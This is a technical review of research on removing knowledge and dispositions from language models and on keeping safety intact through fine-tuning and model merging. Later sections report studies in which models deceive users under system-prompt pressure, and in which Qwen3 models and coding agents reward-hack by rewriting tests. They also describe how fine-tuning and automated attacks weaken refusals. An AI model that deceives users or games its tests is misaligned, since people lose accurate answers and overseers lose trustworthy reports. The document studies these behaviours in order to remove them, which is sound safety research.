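Unlearning should ideally produce a model that behaves as if it had never had the knowledge. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, calls unlearning exact if nobody could distinguish the result from a model retrained without the unwanted data, and approximate if some limited difference remains. Exact unlearning costs too much for large language models, so developers have to use approximate methods.

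### Ways to remove something

Most methods need two sets of examples, a forget set that shows what the model should lose and a retain set that shows what it should keep. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, compared three of them:

- Gradient difference raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set. Each training step reduces L(retain) − L(forget), so the model gets worse at predicting unwanted text and stays good at the rest.
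- Maximising entropy trains the model to spread its predictions evenly over every possible next piece of text when it sees a forget example.
- Representation misdirection (RMU) chooses a random direction and trains the model to move its internal activity towards it on forget examples. On retain examples, it trains the activity to stay close to the original. Later layers then receive little useful information about the unwanted subject.

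Subtracting a task vector is a fourth method. Ilharco and colleagues used it to make GPT-2 less toxic, and contrastive weight steering weakens character traits in a similar way.

Raising the loss is risky because the loss has no upper limit. If a model gives the correct next word a probability p, its loss is −ln p. Lowering p from 0.1 to 0.001 raises the loss from 2.3 to 6.9, and training can always raise it further by changing the weights more. When Ilharco and colleagues trained GPT-2 to raise its loss on toxic comments, the model could no longer predict ordinary text either. Maximising entropy avoids this problem because entropy can't rise any further once the predictions are even.

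### What else the model loses

Two pieces of knowledge are entangled if removing one damages the other. Some of this damage is unavoidable because one subject helps a model learn another. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, trained models with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia, leaving the articles classified as biology out of one model's training data. That model was worse at predicting articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment than a model trained on everything, even though it had trained on all of those articles and spent more of its training on them. It lacked the biology articles that would have helped it with medicine, and nobody had removed anything from its weights. Any method that fully removes biology should therefore cause some of the same loss.

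Other damage depends on the unlearning method. Lee and colleagues tried to remove multiplication and division from a small model while keeping addition and subtraction. After they maximised entropy, the model got 80% of the addition and subtraction problems right and 1.3% of the multiplication and division problems. After misdirection, which removed less and also did more damage, it got 62% and 6.8%. The original model and the skills were the same in both tests, so the additional 18 points of damage can't be evidence that the network has to store the four operations together.

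### Suppressed or removed

A model can also stop showing knowledge that it still has. This is suppression, and it's a different problem from entanglement, where removing one skill does too much damage to other skills.

Lee and colleagues showed that a model's outputs can give no sign that an ability has been suppressed rather than removed. They trained one model with 100 million weights on English and Korean text, and a second on the English text alone. They then trained two students to imitate the English-only model's outputs on both languages. One student started as a copy of the bilingual model, and the other started from random weights. Both learned to match the English-only model almost perfectly. But when trained on Korean, the copy of the bilingual model learned it much faster than the English-only model, while the student that started from random weights learned it about as slowly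 as the English-only model. The same thing happened with multiplication and division.

Two models can behave alike and still differ in this way. Suppose a network stores 1,000 facts, each in its own weight, and every answer passes through one shared output weight, b. Setting b to zero suppresses all the facts, and so does setting the 1,000 fact weights to zero. The two edited networks give identical outputs, but they respond differently when training resumes on a single fact. If b was set to zero, the gradient at first changes only b, which brings back the other 999 facts along with the one being trained. If the fact weights were set to zero, only the fact being trained returns.

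If b also carried answers on other subjects, setting it to zero would damage those too. A single edit can therefore damage other knowledge and still leave the unwanted knowledge in place. To detect suppression, researchers have to retrain the model on some examples, test it on others, and compare its results with those of a model that never had the knowledge.

Most unlearning does badly on such tests. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Ignorance* that several hundred steps of further training, often fewer, had consistently undone earlier safeguards. They also tested circuit breaking, which trains a model so that its activity on harmful examples is at right angles to what it was before. The effect soon wore off when they trained the model on Wikipedia text with no harmful content.

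*KUDA* (2026) cites similar evidence, including cases where removed information came back after the weights were stored at lower precision. This would happen if unlearning had changed the weights so little that rounding erased the changes, as it does with many of the changes from preference training. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) gives another explanation. It finds that unlearning mostly changes the strongest components of a model's internal representations, and that further training easily reverses those changes. Changes to the weaker components last longer, but existing methods barely alter those components.

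### Choosing where a network learns something

All these tests used models whose developers had done nothing to keep functions apart. They show what ordinary training produces, not what a network can be made to do. In *Gradient Routing* (2024), Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues instead decided in advance which weights each example could change:

1. Add some new units to the network before training.
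2. Train on everything, but let examples of the unwanted subject change mainly the new units. The program does this by multiplying the gradients for the other weights by zero, or by a small or negative number.
3. Delete the new units, then train briefly on ordinary text to repair the damage.

Leaving the unwanted examples out of training is simpler than routing, but it only works if the developer can find them all. Routing can still work if the developer misses some. Suppose a model's output on a hazardous question is r + f, where r is an ordinary weight and f a removable one. Both start at zero, and the correct output is 1. Half of the hazardous examples are labelled and change only f, while the rest are unlabelled and change both weights equally. Then f changes at every step and r at every second step, so training ends with f at about 2/3 and r at about 1/3. If the developer had instead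 deleted the labelled examples and trained without f, the unlabelled ones would have raised r to 1.

In one model with 303 million weights, Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to a single position in the network's internal activity. The same position also came to represent Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, an effect they call absorption.

Their largest test used a model with 0.7 billion weights, in which they routed 20 words related to virology to 80 units in each of eight layers. Deleting the units raised the loss by 1.69 on a collection of biology papers and by 1.94 on general text, so at first the deletion hurt general ability more than virology. After a short repair on general text and a little retraining on virology, the loss was still 0.18 higher on the biology papers but only 0.03 higher on general text. This is good evidence of separation, but the forgetting was modest,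 since the model gave each correct word in the biology papers only about 17% less probability than before, on average. In a smaller model whose unwanted examples were all labelled, routing resisted retraining no better than misdirection did, after the researchers adjusted for the damage routing did to general performance.

Selective gradient masking, developed by Shilov and colleagues in Anthropic's fellows programme, is a stricter version. Training on articles labelled as biology changes only one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units in each layer. For some of the other articles, the program switches these parts off so that the rest of the network learns to work without them. Training on articles with no clear label changes the whole network. After training, the developer sets the biology parts to zero.

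Very little of what a model learns from unlabelled text seems to leak into the rest of the network. In a test with English and Spanish children's stories, the researchers left 20% of the Spanish text unlabelled, about 144 million tokens (pieces of words). After deletion, the model performed as well on Spanish as an ordinary model would after training on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights.

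The researchers then retrained the Wikipedia models on a mixture of biology and other articles until the models predicted biology text as well as a model that had never lost that ability.

| How the model lost biology | Retraining steps needed | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| Misdirection after training | 50 | 13 million |
| Biology articles left out | 325 | 85 million |
| Biology, medicine, chemistry and environment articles left out | 350 | 92 million |
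| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

Although the masked model had been trained on the biology articles, it relearned biology as slowly as models that hadn't. It also kept more knowledge of medicine, chemistry and the environment than the model trained without those subjects. It predicted general text slightly worse, as if it had been trained with 5% or 6% less compute. These models are tiny by current standards, and the researchers measured only how well they predict text, not whether they can perform useful or dangerous tasks.

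Masking needs to start early, but *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a way to apply it to an existing mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, a router sends each token to a few of many small sub-networks, called experts. Hazardous text changes only the router and a set of removable experts, while general text changes only the router and the original experts, with the removable ones switched off. The method relies on the original experts losing the hazardous knowledge they already have once general training no longer reinforces it.

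### Starting again without the knowledge

Distillation trains a new model to imitate an old one's outputs. Suppressed knowledge doesn't show in those outputs, so the new model has nothing to copy. In the invented network with b at zero, the new model would be trained on 1,000 blank answers and learn none of the facts. Lee and colleagues found that distilling an unlearned model into a fresh one made the removed skills much slower to return, for all three unlearning methods they used.

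Training a new model takes a lot of compute, so the researchers also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation. The damaged weights are (1 − α)θ + αβN, where θ is the unlearned model's weights, N is random noise, and α and β set the amount of damage. A larger α slows relearning but makes the repair take longer. With strong damage, the 100-million-parameter models resisted relearning as well as models trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, while using 60% to 80% of the compute and needing labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

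The results were less impressive for Gemma-2-2B, a public model with about 2 billion weights. Hazardous knowledge returned more slowly than after unlearning alone, but scores on MMLU, the general knowledge test, were 4.88% lower on average, and other methods balanced the two about as well. Lee and colleagues blame the short repair, which used a dataset only 0.015% the size of the original training data.

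Filtering the pretraining data is the most direct way to keep knowledge out of a model, and O'Brien and colleagues tested it at the largest scale. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens after removing documents related to biological threats. Their filter flags documents that contain at least two terms from a list. A small classifier can then decide which of these to remove. The strictest version skips the classifier and removes all flagged documents, which make up 8% to 9% of the data's documents.

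Filtering used less than 1% of the total training compute, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The filtered models resisted retraining on the missing subject for 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models protected by methods applied after training. They could still answer questions about it when the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer, so they had kept the general ability to understand and use the facts they lacked.

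This shows that a language model can do without those facts, but it doesn't show where an ordinary model stores them or that they could be removed after training.

### Restricting which weights can move

*Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-Tuning* (Iurada, Ciccone and Tommasi, 2025) introduces TaLoS, a fine-tuning method meant to make task vectors easier to add and subtract. It trains only 1% to 10% of the weights, choosing those to which the model's predictions are least sensitive.

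A small task vector has little effect on other tasks if it is orthogonal to the gradients of the model's output on their inputs. Checking this would normally require data from those tasks, but Iurada and colleagues found that the weights the output is least sensitive to are much the same for every task. When they used one task's data to find the least sensitive 10% of weights and set them to zero, accuracy on the other tasks barely changed.

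If k weights each move by at most μ, and the output's sensitivity to each is at most η, the output changes by at most k × μ × η. With 1 million weights, movements of 0.001 and a sensitivity of 0.0001, it changes by at most 0.1. The same limit applies to the task the model is learning, so training can succeed only by making many tiny effects add up on that task's inputs. On other inputs, these effects presumably cancel in part.

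The table shows results for the small CLIP model and T5-Large, a language model with about 0.8 billion weights. Before fine-tuning, CLIP scored 47.7% on the target tasks and 63.3% on the control task, and T5-Large scored 51.7% and 45.7%.

| | CLIP, ordinary | CLIP, TaLoS | T5-Large, ordinary | T5-Large, TaLoS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks after adding the vectors | 71.3% | 79.7% | 75.4% | 79.1% |
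| Target task after subtraction | 24.0% | 11.0% | 41.5% | 37.2% |
| Control task after subtraction | 60.4% | 60.7% | 45.5% | 45.7% |
| Time per training step | 0.37 s | 0.16 s | 0.99 s | 0.49 s |
| Peak memory | 6.5 GiB | 4.7 GiB | 30.0 GiB | 12.1 GiB |

TaLoS uses fewer computing resources than ordinary fine-tuning and gives better results, though its separate CLIP models were probably a little weaker. Dividing accuracy by normalised accuracy suggests they were about 88% accurate, against 93% for ordinary fine-tuning. Under both methods, subtraction removed much less from the language model than from the image model. If many of the language tasks have only two possible answers, guessing would explain part of this difference.

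Training few weights isn't enough by itself to reduce interference. A rival method, LoTA, trains the weights that matter most to each task. On the small CLIP model, its accuracy after merging was 64.9%, worse than ordinary fine-tuning, although it did better on larger versions. Tasks can apparently interfere less when they share a set of unimportant weights than when each changes the weights it depends on most.

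### Removing a disposition

Nearly all of this research concerns knowledge, and it may not carry over to values. O'Brien and colleagues point out that filtering toxic and harmful text has not reliably produced models that resist behaving badly. They tested another team's filtered models and found that these didn't consistently resist harmful fine-tuning for longer than unfiltered ones. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which a model can learn only from a small share of documents, but not for propensities such as toxicity, which need no precise knowledge.

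Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, tried to remove a disposition from two reasoning models with 32 billion weights, QwQ and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. Both models answer many questions correctly when asked neutrally but confirm a user's mistaken answer when the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) tells them to keep the user happy. The researchers wanted to remove this response to pressure and leave the knowledge intact. They built the forget set from each model's own deceptive answers and compared several ways of training on it:

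- Suppression (a method called NPO) makes the deceptive answer less likely without specifying a replacement.
- Neutral imitation trains the model to respond under pressure exactly as it does without pressure.
- PACT, their own method, uses the same honest answers but adds a short passage of reasoning in which the model notes the pressure and decides not to give in. It also trains on harmless uses of system prompts, such as keeping a secret.

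| | Deceptive answers, QwQ | Deceptive answers, R1 | Secrets kept out of 30, QwQ | Secrets kept out of 30, R1 | System instructions followed, QwQ | System instructions followed, R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 66.6% | 50.4% | 27 | 28 | 94.2% | 82.4% |
| Suppression | 2.5% | 25.0% | 18 | 25 | 96.6% | 82.6% |
| Neutral imitation | 0.7% | 2.5% | 2 | 2 | 74.8% | 54.8% |
| PACT | 1.0% | 2.5% | 28 | 25 | 93.6% | 81.4% |

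Neutral imitation taught the models to ignore their instructions, which also made them give away secrets. Mathematics and general knowledge scores hardly changed because those tests have no system prompt. A developer who ran only standard tests would therefore have missed the damage. PACT removed deception and kept discretion, so most of the link between the two came from the training examples. Someone who knew only about neutral imitation might have concluded that they are inseparable in these models.

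Ten further training steps on deceptive examples brought the deception back. By an automatic count, the PACT models then deceived on 59% to 79% of other questions, compared with 71% for the original QwQ and 63% for the original R1. Harmless training did not have this effect. In a test of neutral imitation, 100 more steps on honest answers left deception at 2% in QwQ and 6% in R1. Tang and Khanna also found that the models still registered the pressure internally, and that the edit seemed to be a shift in the late layers that cancelled the pressure's effect. PACT therefore seems to have suppressed the deception rather than removed it.

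The quick return of a disposition is harder to interpret than the quick return of a fact. A model can't relearn a fact without seeing it or something close to it, but a few examples may be enough to teach deception to a model that has never deceived anyone. Such a model would be the right comparison, but none exists. Tang and Khanna instead gave the original models the same ten steps and looked at questions those models had answered honestly. QwQ became deceptive on 44% of these and R1 on 31%, so the unlearned models seem to have kept something that made deception easier to restore. But the original models had resisted pressure on those questions, so deception may be harder than average to teach on them.

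Developers can also try to control where in a network a disposition forms. Cloud and colleagues trained a very small network to walk to two kinds of square on a grid, routing the updates for each kind to a separate module. They could then make the network seek only one kind of square, even with labels for as few as 1% of the squares.

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating. Qwen3-8B had to solve number puzzles by writing a short program and a test for it, and it could cheat by rewriting the test. The researchers froze the original weights and added two sets of new neurons, one of them removable. Training on attempts that an automatic check flagged as cheating changed only the removable set, while training on all other attempts changed both.

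By the end of training, the full model cheated on up to 38% of attempts. Deleting the removable neurons nearly eliminated the cheating, including kinds that the check couldn't detect. When the researchers then tested the model on a version of the puzzles that left no room for cheating, it still solved about 16 percentage points more than before training.

A control shows that the separation doesn't arise by itself. When Ward and colleagues let every attempt change both sets of neurons and then deleted one set, the model solved as many puzzles but still cheated about 22% of the time. Ordinary training had spread the skill and the cheating across both sets.

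The method can remove useful skills if they end up in the removable neurons. And if a model learns only to cheat, it never produces an honest solution for training to reinforce. In six simpler tasks with a much smaller model, routing often led to worse performance on the intended task than penalising the cheating the check detected.

The largest experiment trained Qwen3-32B to imitate records of coding agents, half of which contained cheating. After deleting the removable neurons, the researchers tested the model on 99 new tasks. With an ordinary prompt, it rarely cheated, but neither did most of the comparison models. When the prompt told it to cheat, it never did, whereas the untrained model and a model trained only on honest records each cheated on roughly 30% of tasks. Deletion alone can't explain why it cheated less than the untrained model, because the original weights were frozen and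 still contained whatever made that model willing to cheat. The remaining trained neurons must have learned to counteract that willingness or to ignore the instruction. At least part of the result is therefore suppression, even though the researchers had decided in advance where the cheating should be stored.

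## Safety methods that assume values can be isolated

Gradient routing and selective masking control where a network learns a behaviour, so they have to be applied before it learns that behaviour. Most people who fine-tune a chat model start with one that is already trained. Fine-tuning it on their own data can make it refuse fewer harmful requests, even if the data contains nothing harmful. The methods in this table try to prevent or repair such damage by editing weights, and each assumes that some aspect of safety can be isolated.

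| Method | What it does | What has to be separate |
|---|---|---|
| RESTA (2024) | Adds a safety vector to the fine-tuned model | The vector's effects: it must barely change answers on the task |
| LSSF (2025) | Adds only the main directions of a safety vector | The main directions of safety and of other abilities |
| Safe LoRA (2024) | Keeps the part of a weight change that lies along the directions of alignment training | Safe and unsafe directions of change |
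| SafeMERGE | Treats selected layers differently from the rest | Layers |
| LED-Merging | Gives different models' changes to different neurons | Weights |
| SubSafe-Merge (2026) | Deletes the part of a weight change that lies along refusal directions | Refusal directions and skill directions |

### Adding safety back

Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, assume that fine-tuning changes a safe model's weights by δ_task − λδ_safe. The first term is the change that teaches the task, and the second moves the weights in the opposite direction to a safety vector, δ_safe. Their method, RESTA, adds γδ_safe to the fine-tuned model's weights, which cancels the second term exactly if γ = λ.

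Alignment training makes a model helpful as well as safe, so subtracting the base model's weights from the chat model's would give a vector that mixes the two. To get a vector more specific to safety, Bhardwaj and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat to answer 100 harmful questions and subtracted the resulting weights from those of the original chat model. They then added half of this vector to models fine-tuned on code, mathematics, or instructions in Chinese, Hindi or English. The table shows the average share of harmful answers to their own set of 550 questions.

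| | Original | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, with DARE | Fine-tuned, safety vector added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 2.2% | 33.6% | 31.5% | 13.2% |
| Full fine-tuning | 2.2% | 22.2% | 22.0% | 4.7% |

Randomly dropping 30% of the fine-tuning change with DARE barely helped, as expected, since DARE preserves the change's average effect. Adding the safety vector lowered task scores by 2.4% on average after LoRA training and 0.5% after full fine-tuning. The 100 training questions came from the same set of 550, but the vector also worked on three other question sets. It worked less well in Vietnamese, where it cut harmful answers from 54% to 27% after LoRA training, still far above the original model's 10%.

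The results show that the safety vector has little effect on these tasks, but not that fine-tuning had moved the model backwards along it. Fine-tuning might weaken refusal through one set of weights while the vector strengthens it through another. Measuring how much of each fine-tuning change lay along the vector would test this. The task scores also give little information about whether the repaired models refuse harmless requests more often.

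In *LSSF*, Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2025) add only the main directions of a safety vector, using the concentration of safety information in each layer to decide how many to add there. They report that these directions stay stable during fine-tuning, are isolated from general capabilities, and restore safety with minimal loss on the task. The claim of isolation conflicts with projection experiments by Ponkshe and colleagues, in which the leading directions of safety training also strengthened mathematical ability. Adding a vector may do little harm to a task even if the vector uses directions that other training depends on.

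### Projecting onto the alignment directions

*Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) edits the fine-tuning change instead of adding to it. The method subtracts the base model's weights from the chat model's to get an alignment matrix V for each layer, and assumes that changes along V's directions are safe. It replaces the LoRA change with its projection onto those directions in the layers where projection would alter the change most, and leaves the other layers as they are.

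The exact projection is V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ. If V is square, this formula requires it to be invertible and then equals the identity, which leaves every change as it was. Hsu and colleagues nevertheless report large safety gains with it, so their calculation must have departed from the formula, perhaps through rounding.

By default, the method replaces the projection with a faster substitute, C = VVᵀ/‖V‖, where ‖V‖ is the length of V. This isn't a projection, because doubling V doubles C. It multiplies the change along each of V's directions by σ²/‖V‖, where σ is V's strength in that direction. The squared strengths add up to ‖V‖², so for an n × n matrix the average factor is ‖V‖/n, which is the root-mean-square size of V's entries. If alignment training typically changed each weight by 0.001, C would shrink the fine-tuning change a thousandfold on average. The change would shrink less along V's strongest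 directions, but in most layers the method probably removes nearly all of it.

The results of fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples fit this explanation. Here Hsu and colleagues applied C to every layer they had trained.

| | Answer quality (out of 10) | Harm score (1 to 5) | Harmful requests not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original | 6.31 | 1.06 | 3.0% |
| Llama 2, harmful fine-tuning | 4.54 | 4.66 | 95.8% |
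| Llama 2, Safe LoRA | 6.34 | 1.06 | 3.0% |
| Llama 3, original | 5.18 | 1.10 | 7.3% |
| Llama 3, harmful fine-tuning | 5.85 | 4.64 | 94.8% |
| Llama 3, Safe LoRA | 5.05 | 1.10 | 6.4% |

Every score returned to roughly its value before fine-tuning. Llama 3 also lost the improvement in answer quality that the harmful training had incidentally caused.

For Llama 2, undoing the fine-tuning counts as a gain in usefulness, because the model gave better answers before it was fine-tuned. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) argues that comparisons between defences mean little unless the fine-tuning aims at a specific capability. Otherwise nobody can tell whether a defence kept what the user wanted the model to learn.

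One of Hsu and colleagues' experiments meets that standard. They mixed the 100 harmful examples with 1,000 dialogues to summarise and applied C to only seven layers, about 11% of those trained. Llama 2's harm score fell from 2.63 to 1.30, while its summary score, which was 34% before fine-tuning, fell only from 50.7% to 49.8%. So the changes in those seven layers affected safety but hardly affected summarising. Deleting the changes in seven random layers instead would show whether V had helped to find the layers that mattered.

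### Deleting the refusal directions

SubSafe-Merge gives nearly the opposite instruction. Ma and colleagues delete the part of a weight change that lies in a safety subspace and keep the rest:

θ_merged = θ_base + λ(τ − Pτ)

Here P projects onto a few output directions in each layer, found by comparing the chat model with a public copy that has had refusal removed. The method was tested by merging the same kind of copy into three chat models at λ = 0.6. The table shows how often the models gave harmful answers to fixed requests and under an automated search for text that makes a model comply.

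| | Fixed requests, unmerged | Plain merge | SubSafe-Merge | Under attack, unmerged | Plain merge | SubSafe-Merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.5% | 46.0% | 18.2% | 48% | 54% | 36% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.0% | 30.7% | 18.0% | 22% | 34% | 16% |
| Mistral-7B | 48.3% | 59.0% | 48.0% | 50% | 68% | 66% |

On fixed requests, all three models returned to their original level. Mistral was still easy to attack, as it had been before the merge, because the method removes only the damage the merge adds. The lower attack rates for Qwen and Llama probably aren't a real improvement on the unmerged models, since the attack covered only 50 requests. An attack that rewords requests succeeded against Qwen 76% of the time both before the merge and after the repair.

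How much SubSafe-Merge repairs depends on how the merged weight change weakened refusal. These results are for Qwen, whose original rate was again 19.5%.

| Weight change merged into Qwen | Share in the safety subspace | Harmful answers, plain merge | Harmful answers, SubSafe-Merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal removed by the same recipe | 99% | 46% | 18% |
| Refusal removed by another recipe | 32% | 62% | 42% |
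| Retrained not to refuse | 0.1% | 47% | 45% |
| Trained on harmless general instructions | 3.4% | 28% | 29% |

The last row matters most to an ordinary user because it describes the kind of erosion that harmless fine-tuning causes, which the method doesn't repair.

Even the first row is weak evidence of isolation. The subspace contains 99.3% of the change's squared length, so deleting that part leaves about 8% of the change's length. At λ = 0.6, the remainder is as long as the whole change at λ = 0.05, so the merged model is almost the original Qwen. Ma and colleagues compared the method with a weaker plain merge, which gave harmful answers to 26% of requests, but they used λ = 0.2, which makes the change four times as long as that remainder. Qwen's mathematics score stayed at 80% in every version, but the merge wasn't meant to teach mathematics.

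There is better evidence that the projection would spare skills. Only about 0.1% of the squared length of the weight changes from skill training lies in the subspace, roughly the share expected by chance for a few random directions among thousands. A harder test would be to merge a single weight change that both taught a skill and removed refusal.

SafeMERGE makes the same kind of decision for whole layers. The version Ma and colleagues tested deletes a layer's entire change if more than a set share of that change lies in the safety subspace. It deleted the same 57 of 339 layers whether the threshold was 30%, 50% or 70%. It matched SubSafe-Merge on mathematics, fixed requests and the rewording attack, so separating directions within a layer brought no measurable benefit in these tests. The two methods should differ when one layer contains both a useful change and a harmful one.

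LED-Merging ("location-election-disjoint") locates the neurons that matter to each model, chooses among them, and keeps the conflicting changes in disjoint sets. This is the strictest kind of separation in the weights, but it doesn't guarantee separate behaviour, as Case 2 of the two-weight model showed. Ma and colleagues note that the safety tests for RESTA, SafeMERGE and LED-Merging all used fixed requests, which leaves open how well the repaired models resist attack.

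### How harmless training does damage

One explanation for the erosion is that a few examples in a harmless dataset have gradients that oppose safety. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) finds that such examples are sufficient to break safety but not necessary. According to the paper, fine-tuning leaves the model's representation of harm in place and disrupts the step that turns it into a refusal, mainly in the late layers. A defence that protected only the representation would then not prevent the damage.

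*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* explains how training can harm safety even if its first step doesn't touch it. The argument needs three conditions: safety is sensitive to only a few directions in the weights, the fine-tuning gradient starts at nearly right angles to them, and the curvature of the fine-tuning loss bends the path towards them. After training for a short time t, the weights have moved by approximately

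−tg + ½t²Hg

where g is the first gradient and H describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. The first term has almost nothing in the sensitive directions, but the second may have. Movement in those directions then grows with t², and since the loss of safety grows with the square of that movement, it grows with t⁴.

For example, suppose the fine-tuning loss is −w₁ − w₁w₂, both weights start at zero, and safety falls by w₂². The first step raises only w₁. Once w₁ is above zero, raising w₂ also lowers the loss, so training raises both weights. After time t, w₁ is about t and w₂ is about t²/2. Safety has then fallen by about t⁴/4, so doubling the training time makes the drop about 16 times as large.

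A defence that checks only the first gradient would detect no danger here. But the paper's suggestion that existing subspace defences all fail for this reason is too strong. Deleting the movement along w₂, either at every step or from the final weight change, would remove all of the damage in the example. Defences with fixed directions fail if the sensitive directions rotate as the weights change, and the paper also predicts this rotation.

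Measuring the curvature term in a language model would take too much computation, so the paper instead tests whether the total weight change after training overlaps with directions that safe answers are sensitive to. After full fine-tuning, the overlap mostly distinguished more damaging datasets from less damaging ones, but after LoRA training it didn't. The overlap score also grows with the square of the weight change's length, so it may partly measure how far training moved the model. The damage didn't occur in every model. LoRA training on 100 mathematics problems raised the harm score of Qwen3-1.7B from 1.24 to 3.63, while that of Llama-3.2-3B stayed at about 1.1.

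*A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility* gives more direct evidence from Pythia-70M, a very small language model. The paper fine-tuned the model, resumed training on pretraining data, and split the resulting rise in fine-tuning loss into a part due to slope and a part due to curvature. The curvature part mattered more when the fine-tuning data had contained less pretraining text. The loss also curved sharply along the direction in which the model was returning.

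*A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* (2026) proposes that such a return is common because early training is long and shapes the model deeply, while alignment moves it only a short way, so later training tends to pull it back. The paper defines a reversion direction from the model's training history and compares it with the drift in the model's internal activity during harmless fine-tuning. The cosine similarity between the two was 0.43 after one update and 0.65 after 20, far above chance.

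Blocking movement along this one direction lowered the rate of harmful answers from 19.0% to 8.5%, with little loss in task performance. The paper states that this may not be the only direction for safety. The comparison with random directions covers the drift but not the benefit of blocking it.

The blocked direction accounted for much of the drift. Without blocking, the cosine between the two was 0.648 at step 100, so 42% of the drift's squared length lay along that direction. If harm grew in proportion to squared length, removing that much drift in any direction would lower harmful answers to about 11%. This estimate is crude, but it is fairly close to the measured 8.5%, which had an uncertainty of 1.5 points, so much of the benefit could have come from less movement overall.

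### Isolating safety or limiting movement

Ponkshe and colleagues found no subspace specific to safety, but these defences can still partly succeed because changing a model less can protect safety without isolating it. Keeping most of a weight change can preserve nearly all of its benefit and remove much of its damage, as when averaging the weights from before and after preference training. Any method that shrinks the change can therefore look selective.

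This would also explain why apparently contradictory methods can both seem to work. Safe LoRA keeps the part of a weight change that lies along the alignment directions, while SubSafe-Merge deletes the part along the refusal directions. The two sets of directions come from different comparisons, so the methods aren't strict opposites, but both make the weight change smaller. Yang, Zhang and colleagues find in *AsFT* that moving the weights perpendicular to the difference between an aligned and an unaligned model quickly harms safety. Nearly every possible change is nearly perpendicular to any single direction, which suggests that safety depends on much more than that one difference.

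RESTA's success is harder to explain as the result of a smaller step away from the original model. If the safety vector is at right angles to the fine-tuning change, adding it moves the model further from the original. The success is therefore evidence that adding this vector strengthens refusal, though many other directions might do the same.

Comparison with a random subspace of equal size would help show whether deleting a safety subspace works because it isolates safety or only because it makes the change smaller. When Ponkshe and colleagues made this comparison, deleting the leading alignment directions reduced harm no faster than deleting random ones and lowered mathematics performance more. For small subspaces, however, matching the number of directions isn't enough. Eight random directions out of 4,096 hold about 0.2% of a typical change, so deleting them would do almost nothing.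 Deleting the safety subspace would therefore have a larger effect even if only the amount removed mattered.

The comparison therefore needs a second control, which shrinks the whole fine-tuning change until the model keeps the same task gain as it does under the defence. Suppose fine-tuning raises a task score by 20 points and the rate of harmful answers to 40%, and a defence keeps 15 of those points and cuts harmful answers to 10%. If shrinking the change to a 15-point gain also cuts harmful answers to 10%, the choice of subspace contributed nothing. If it cuts them only to 25%, the choice of subspace accounts for the further drop to 10%.

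An even simpler test for Safe LoRA is to replace V with a random matrix of the same length. The average shrinking factor would be identical, so if safety recovered equally well, the method's success would come from shrinking rather than from any information about alignment in V.

A defence can also work without identifying which weights store values. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* (Bach et al., 2026) uses curvature to find weight changes that raise the loss on harmful answers while preserving task performance. This only requires that some change can affect harmful answers much more than task performance, which is possible even if every weight contributes to both.
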